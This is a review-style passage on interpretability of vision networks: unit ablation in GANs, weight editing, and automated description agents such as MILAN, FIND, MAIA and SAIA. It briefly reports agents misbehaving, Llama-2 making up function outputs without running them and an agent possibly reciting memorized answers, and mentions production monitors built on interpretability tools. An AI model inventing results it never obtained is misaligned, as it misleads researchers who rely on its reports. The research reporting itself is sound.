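### Switching units on and off in an image generator

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to make images by competing against a second that tries to tell them from real ones. The first network's units activate before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" can only help to produce a tree, not detect one. The researchers can look at the finished picture to see whether it did.

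Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that generate scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. Broden's hand-made labels did not cover the generated images, so the researchers labelled them with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to an object class. They then computed the IoU between each unit's activation map and the regions labelled as each kind of object. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of various colours, materials and angles, with an IoU of 0.34.

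To measure cause, they forced a set of units to a high value and generated an image, then forced the same units to zero and generated it again. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object appears:

effect = (average area of trees with the units on) − (average area of trees with the units off)

If trees cover 30% of the picture with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 25 percentage points. The researchers also divided the effect by how common the object normally is, so that they could compare rare objects with common ones. Testing every possible set of 20 units out of 512 would take far too long, so they gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1, adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, and penalised large settings to keep the set small.

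In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs got smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suspected that the GAN had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Another possibility is that more than 20 units produce them. In a living-room generator, 65 units in one layer matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave 45.

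The 2020 study includes a cleaner test of the labels, because the researchers chose units by label without first checking their effect. They switched off the 20 units in a church generator with the highest IoU for trees. Over 10,000 images, the area of trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The change matched the labels, although nearly half of the tree area remained.

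Some units produced visible flaws. A person could find 20 such units in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. Switching them off reduced the distance between generated and real images, by a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. These figures are for images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average image from the same GAN would have improved less.

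The effect of switching units on depended on the location. When the researchers activated 20 door units at one spot in a church scene, a door appeared if the spot was on a building, especially where there was already a window. Its size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same activation produced no door. The researchers traced the signal through the later layers and found that it grew much more near buildings than near trees or sky, but they could not say how the GAN suppressed it. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activity of other units, and a "door unit" helps make doors only in places where the GAN makes doors. The group turned these controls into GANPaint, a tool that lets people add or erase objects such as trees and domes by brushing over a picture.

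These methods can't find what a GAN never learned, because there is no unit to inspect. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such gaps by segmenting 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and comparing the area each kind of object covered. The church generator made too few people, cars and fences. They then took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the GAN's later layers could produce. In the reconstructions, plausible scenery replaced large human figures. Because the generated churches looked good, a person viewing them could easily miss that the images had almost no people.

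### From finding causes to editing rules

Switching off a unit changes one image at a time, and leaving it off permanently affects everything else the unit does. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead tried to change a single rule in the weights. They treated a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key is the list of numbers arriving at one place in the image, which might represent "top of a tower". The value is the pattern the layer outputs in response, which later becomes a dome. The layer's weights form a matrix W, and looking up a key means multiplying it by W: value = W × key.

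Suppose there are only two keys, (1, 0) for tower tops and (0, 1) for walls. Multiplying W by (1, 0) returns the first column of W, and multiplying W by (0, 1) returns the second. Overwriting the first column with the value for a tree therefore puts trees on top of towers and leaves walls unchanged.

Real keys overlap. If the key for walls were (0.6, 0.8), overwriting the first column would change walls too. The remedy is to change W only along a direction that is perpendicular to the wall key, such as (0.8, −0.6). A real layer has far more keys than it has room for perpendicular directions, so the method picks the direction that disturbs the other keys least overall:

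new W = old W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the key to change, C summarises how all the keys overlap, and Λ is a list of numbers chosen to make k* return the new value.

In one test, this edit turned 92% of the area of domes in a church generator into spires. Retraining all the weights on the same examples converted 41% and changed far more of the rest of the picture. Another test compared the edit with switching off units. The generator had learned to add watermarks like those on stock photographs, and a sample of 1,000 images had 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most closely linked to the text left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 and began to distort the churches. The edit removed all the watermarks with little other change. The group's own results therefore suggest that a direction across many units can be a better way to control a concept than any set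 of whole units, as critics of single-unit labels would expect.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Torralba and Bau, applied the method to classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). To help VGG-16 recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they replaced the road with snow in one photograph of a police van, then edited a layer so that the snowy road gave the same value as the original. The network then made fewer errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, while retraining on the same example didn't help. The danger was that the edited network would stop recognising things that belong in snow. On 246 ordinary test images containing snow, its accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

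They also fixed a known weakness of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Sticking a note reading "iPod" on a teapot made CLIP classify the teapot as an iPod. An edit that mapped the written word to a blank patch corrected every such error in their test.

In a larger test with artificially altered images, edits based on three examples from one class often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 points. Retraining usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. The edits relied on more than three examples, though, because Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer to edit and other settings using a validation set that included altered images from the other classes. Someone with only three examples would have to guess these settings or borrow them from elsewhere, as the team did for the snow and iPod tests.

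They also used the altered images to find out what a classifier relies on. Changing the look of grass cut VGG-16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but did not affect its accuracy on collies. This test exposes the kind of shortcut that Torralba and Efros had worried about in 2011, and it does not require examining the network's internal units.

### Objections to ablation

Switching off a unit can put a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Many units are at zero for most images, but setting the snow and mountain units to zero while the network processes a snowy mountain creates a combination of activations that no photograph would produce. Removing 492 of 512 units is even more extreme. Some of the damage may come from this unusual state rather than from the loss of information about snow.

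A common remedy is to replace the activation with an average. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, does this for the parts of the image that show a particular object, on the grounds that the average stays within the range of activations the model has processed. But an average can be unusual too. The average of a patch of sky and a patch of road, for example, may not match anything in a photograph. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of replacement.

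Other units can also hide a unit's importance. If either of two units is enough to recognise snow, the network fails only when both are removed, so testing each one alone would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos raised this problem in their paper on selectivity, and *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an example from a language model, where removing a single readable unit barely affected the predictions. It proposes removing a direction shared by many units instead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes another solution, Neuron Shapley, which scores each unit in a way that accounts for units that matter only together. The 2020 study partly deals with the problem by removing units in groups, but it ranked them one by one, so it could have missed pairs of this kind.

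Large damage from switching off a unit doesn't prove that the unit has a specific role. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that switching off a few highly ranked units in models that handle both images and text makes them produce nonsense whatever the input. Those units are important, but the result gives no reason to link them to any concept. The ski resort result is more informative because overall accuracy across scenes hardly changed.

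It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond the CNNs and GANs of that period. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports ablations on a vision transformer. In its late layers, the features most active for a class were no longer the ones pushing the network towards that class, and some pushed it away. A label based on what activates a unit most would be a poor guide to the unit's role in those layers.

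Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain more broadly that the field relies on appealing pictures and too rarely states in advance what result would prove an explanation wrong. The tree experiment is the group's best evidence by that standard, because the group picked units by their labels alone and switching them off could have left the trees in place. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal methods come closer to the standard than others, but that a proper test still needs a stable unit to intervene on and predictable effects. GAN Dissection shows how hard it is to predict effects. Switching off 20 window units removed most windows from conference rooms, which would suggest the same result for bedrooms, but the same procedure in a bedroom generator mostly made windows smaller or fewer.

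## Descriptions of units in plain language, and the agents that write them

The experiments on trees and ski resorts relied on lists of labels that happened to include trees and snow, but many units respond to things that no list contains. One unit in a scene classifier activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass alone. Network Dissection could label it "grass" but had no way to include the animals in the label. A longer list would help only a little, because nobody can list in advance every combination of object, place and shape that a network might learn.

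Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced Network Dissection's fixed list of concepts with free text in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their method, MILAN, takes the image regions that most activate a unit and generates a phrase describing them, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

### How MILAN chooses a description

The team first needed examples of such phrases, so they took about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted. For each unit, three workers on Mechanical Turk then described what the highlighted regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions.

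The team trained two models on these. The first estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for a particular set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Suppose the probability that people would write "objects" is 5%, both for this unit and for units in general. The probability that they would write "grass near animals" is 2% for this unit, but only 0.01% for units in general. An ordinary captioning model would choose "objects", because 5% is more than 2%. If λ is 1, the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1 for "objects" and 200 for "grass near animals", so the specific phrase scores much higher. In practice this setting produced clumsy phrases, because it also penalises common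 words such as "the". The team set λ to 0.2, and "grass near animals" still scores higher, at −2.07 compared with −2.40 for "objects".

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by training it without one network's units, then comparing its descriptions of those units with human ones. They measured similarity with BERTScore. Across four classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. The comparison favours MILAN somewhat, since it learned from the same kind of annotators and could pick up their phrasing as well as their meaning. The researchers call the test mainly a sanity check. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as describing a unit that responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes", and a unit for crowds as "athletes".

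The descriptions let researchers search a network by keyword. The team searched networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces and found 142 units that responded to faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary version. Some of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, so blurring had not stopped the networks from learning such features.

For their editing test, they trained a small CNN on ten classes of photographs, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. In the test images the name was random and usually wrong. The network's accuracy on these was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text. Deleting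 units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. However, the team used the misleading test images to decide how many units to delete. When they decided without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

### FIND: functions with known answers

Nobody knows exactly what a unit in a real network computes, so a human description of it is only a stand-in for the truth. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by writing more than 2,000 functions themselves. Most work on numbers or strings of letters, but some imitate units, such as one that returns a high value for words related to road transport. Others have a deliberate flaw. One gives the capital of any country outside South America but returns "undefined" for South American countries.

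A system under test can run each function but can't see its code. For a numeric function, it has to write code that closely reproduces the outputs. To test a description in words, a separate language model picks which of three examples fits it. Only one of the three comes from the function, so guessing is right a third of the time.

Schwettmann and colleagues compared two approaches. One gives a language model a fixed set of examples to describe, as MILAN does with images. The other uses the model as an automated interpretability agent, which chooses inputs, runs the function on them and revises its description. They also tried giving an agent the examples to start with. GPT-4, the best model they tested, had these success rates:

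| Type of function | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Agent with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Looks up a fact | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

For the concept functions, good examples mattered more than experiments. Agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. Experiments helped more with functions involving facts, where an agent can look for exceptions. GPT-4's code was right for only 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

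The agent made a typical error on the road transport function. The function returned 0.98 for both "car" and "bus", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat". The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, although that would include trains and its own results showed a low value for "train". Weaker models did worse, and Llama-2 often made up a function's output without running it.

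### An experiment by MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to vision networks. Its agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA writes short programs that call tools to find the images that activate a unit most, generate new images from text, edit images and describe the results.

MIT CSAIL's article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one experiment. MAIA first retrieved the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It hypothesized that the unit responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The photographs could not show which hypothesis was right, because these features often appear together, so MAIA generated and edited images to test each one separately.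 When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the unit's response rose. The chin and expression were already in the picture, so the result suggests that the unit responds to neckwear, and not only to neckties. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the wearer matters.

To score the descriptions, they had GPT-4 turn each one into prompts for images that should activate the unit and for neutral images that should not. They then generated the images and measured the unit's actual response. Eight interpretability researchers, using the same tools as MAIA, described a quarter of the units for comparison. The average activations in two of the networks were:

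| Network and type of image | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, should activate | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-152, neutral | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| CLIP, should activate | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| CLIP, neutral | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.89 |

MAIA did better than MILAN and came close to the experts. But nearly all of its advantage over MILAN in ResNet-152 came from the last group of layers, where units respond to whole objects and scenes. In the three groups before that, the two methods were practically tied.

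The team also built 85 artificial units whose concepts they knew. These units respond to simple things, such as stripes or a dog with a leash, because the software behind them can't detect anything subtler. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of the units to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to the experts' 53% of the time.

MAIA also helped to remove a misleading cue. The team trained a CNN on pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. When they changed the pairings, accuracy was 73.1%. They picked the 50 most informative units in the last layer, and MAIA tested whether each one responded to a single breed against any background, then kept 22. A simple classifier using only those 22 reached 83.7%, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. MAIA had no pictures with balanced backgrounds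 to work from, but its instructions pointed it to the problem by listing the five backgrounds and explaining that a good unit should ignore them.

MAIA searched a classifier for biases and found that it was likely to mislabel black labradors. The team calls this part of the work exploratory.

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions, and that the faulty pictures led to wrong conclusions. MAIA also showed confirmation bias. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a unit more strongly than any of the real photographs, then stopped and wrote a description that fitted only that scene. To reduce the problem, the team let MAIA send images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that had not been given its hypotheses. They still say that a person has to supervise the process, and that a bias may exist even if MAIA fails to find it.

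### An agent that tests its own conclusion

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) addressed the tendency to stop too early. Their agent, SAIA, studies a whole network's output instead of a single unit. It looks for image features that the network relies on to recognise something, as a boat classifier might rely on water.

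SAIA starts with experiments like MAIA's. Once it has a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for two groups of images, one that should score high if the conclusion is right and one that should score low. If the network's scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA looks at the images that didn't score as predicted and starts again. In one run it concluded that a network recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. In the test images, high scores went with children touching or playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

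Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial recognition systems with 18 kinds of built-in reliance. One system, for example, scored birds lower when they weren't on a beach. When the reliance was strong, SAIA did modestly better than three other methods, including versions of MILAN and MAIA. A language model acting as judge chose SAIA's description over theirs 59 to 62% of the time.

The difference was larger when a system relied on two things. SAIA found both in four of the five systems that required the two together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. It found both in only one of the five systems where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. The MAIA-style agent never found both. With only five systems of each kind, these results are rough.

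SAIA also produced new findings about real networks. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This matters for a detector meant for self-driving cars, because pedestrians do not always use crosswalks.

### Objections to automated descriptions

The main objection is that a fluent description can fit a unit's top images and still fail to predict how the unit responds to other images. Comparing MILAN's descriptions with human ones cannot reveal such failures, because the human annotators also saw only the top images.

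Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead measured how well a description correlated with a unit's activations over a whole image collection. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per description. They cut the cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the most informative images and allowing for mistakes when combining the ratings. The best method was Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted list of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat recent methods that use large language models to write sentences. Members of the same group had developed Linear Explanations, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, the result raises doubts about the move from lists to sentences, because a weighted list can predict a unit's strong and weak responses, even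 though a sentence can express more.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to doubt these descriptions. It used generated descriptions to predict the activations of units in a model that handles images and text. For units that respond to images, descriptions written from the top examples scored 0.160, while those written from random examples scored 0.140. This small difference suggests that the descriptions contain little that is specific to the unit.

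The best reply is that agents don't have to rely on top images. MAIA's bow tie experiment distinguished between explanations that the photographs could not, and SAIA rejects conclusions that make bad predictions. This answers only part of the objection, because the test images come from the descriptions and can miss a response that nobody has thought of. If a unit responds to bow ties and bicycle wheels, a description that mentions only bow ties can pass, because no test image needs to contain a wheel. Checking the description against a large collection of ordinary photographs is more likely to reveal the missing response.

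Another objection is that a language model's reports may reflect its assumptions rather than the evidence. SAIA did worse on systems with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that favoured men, than on systems with familiar ones. Li and colleagues think this is probably because of assumptions built into the underlying language model.

Torralba and several of his collaborators found a more serious version of this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits in language models. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they compared the agent's explanations with those human researchers had published for six circuits, the agent seemed competitive. But it did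 no better than the same model given a fixed batch of results and asked to answer in one pass, even though the agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

Part of the reason may be that Claude had memorized some answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit without running any experiments, it listed components and their published roles. They then scrambled the experimental results by increasing amounts. Accuracy barely changed until the results were about 70% noise, then fell sharply, which shows that the agent used the evidence. Accuracy may have held steady before that because the agent was relying on memory, or because it could still interpret the results despite the noise.

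The published answers weren't fully reliable either. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in a check of 150 texts, its strongest attention was there only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the published label would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, human experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can show that components belong together, but not that the description of what they do is correct.

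*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an independent study, also warns that agents may recall published roles. It found that agents can produce useful explanations, though no underlying model was best throughout, and suggests using agents to look for mechanisms that earlier analyses missed. Their weaknesses matter less there because a researcher can check a suggestion before relying on it.

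### Later work and influence

David Bau, the first author of *Network Dissection*, moved to Northeastern University and applied the approach to language models. He co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which continues his work on editing image generators, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) cites both. Bau also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), about the effort to work out how networks compute their outputs, with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Sarah Schwettmann completed her doctorate at MIT in 2021, stayed as a research scientist and co-led the work on FIND and MAIA. Bolei Zhou's class activation maps remain a standard reference, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*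 (2026), on checking descriptions of units, cites them alongside MAIA.

Oikarinen and colleagues call Network Dissection perhaps the first automated method for describing single units of vision networks in words. Newer work, such as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), often treats single units as a starting point with well-known limits, including superposition.

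This work has also influenced neuroscience, which originally inspired Torralba's group. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses automated methods to describe monkeys' visual neurons in words, and cites both FIND and MAIA.

Interpretability teams at two AI companies have turned to more practical aims. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that his team has moved from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence.
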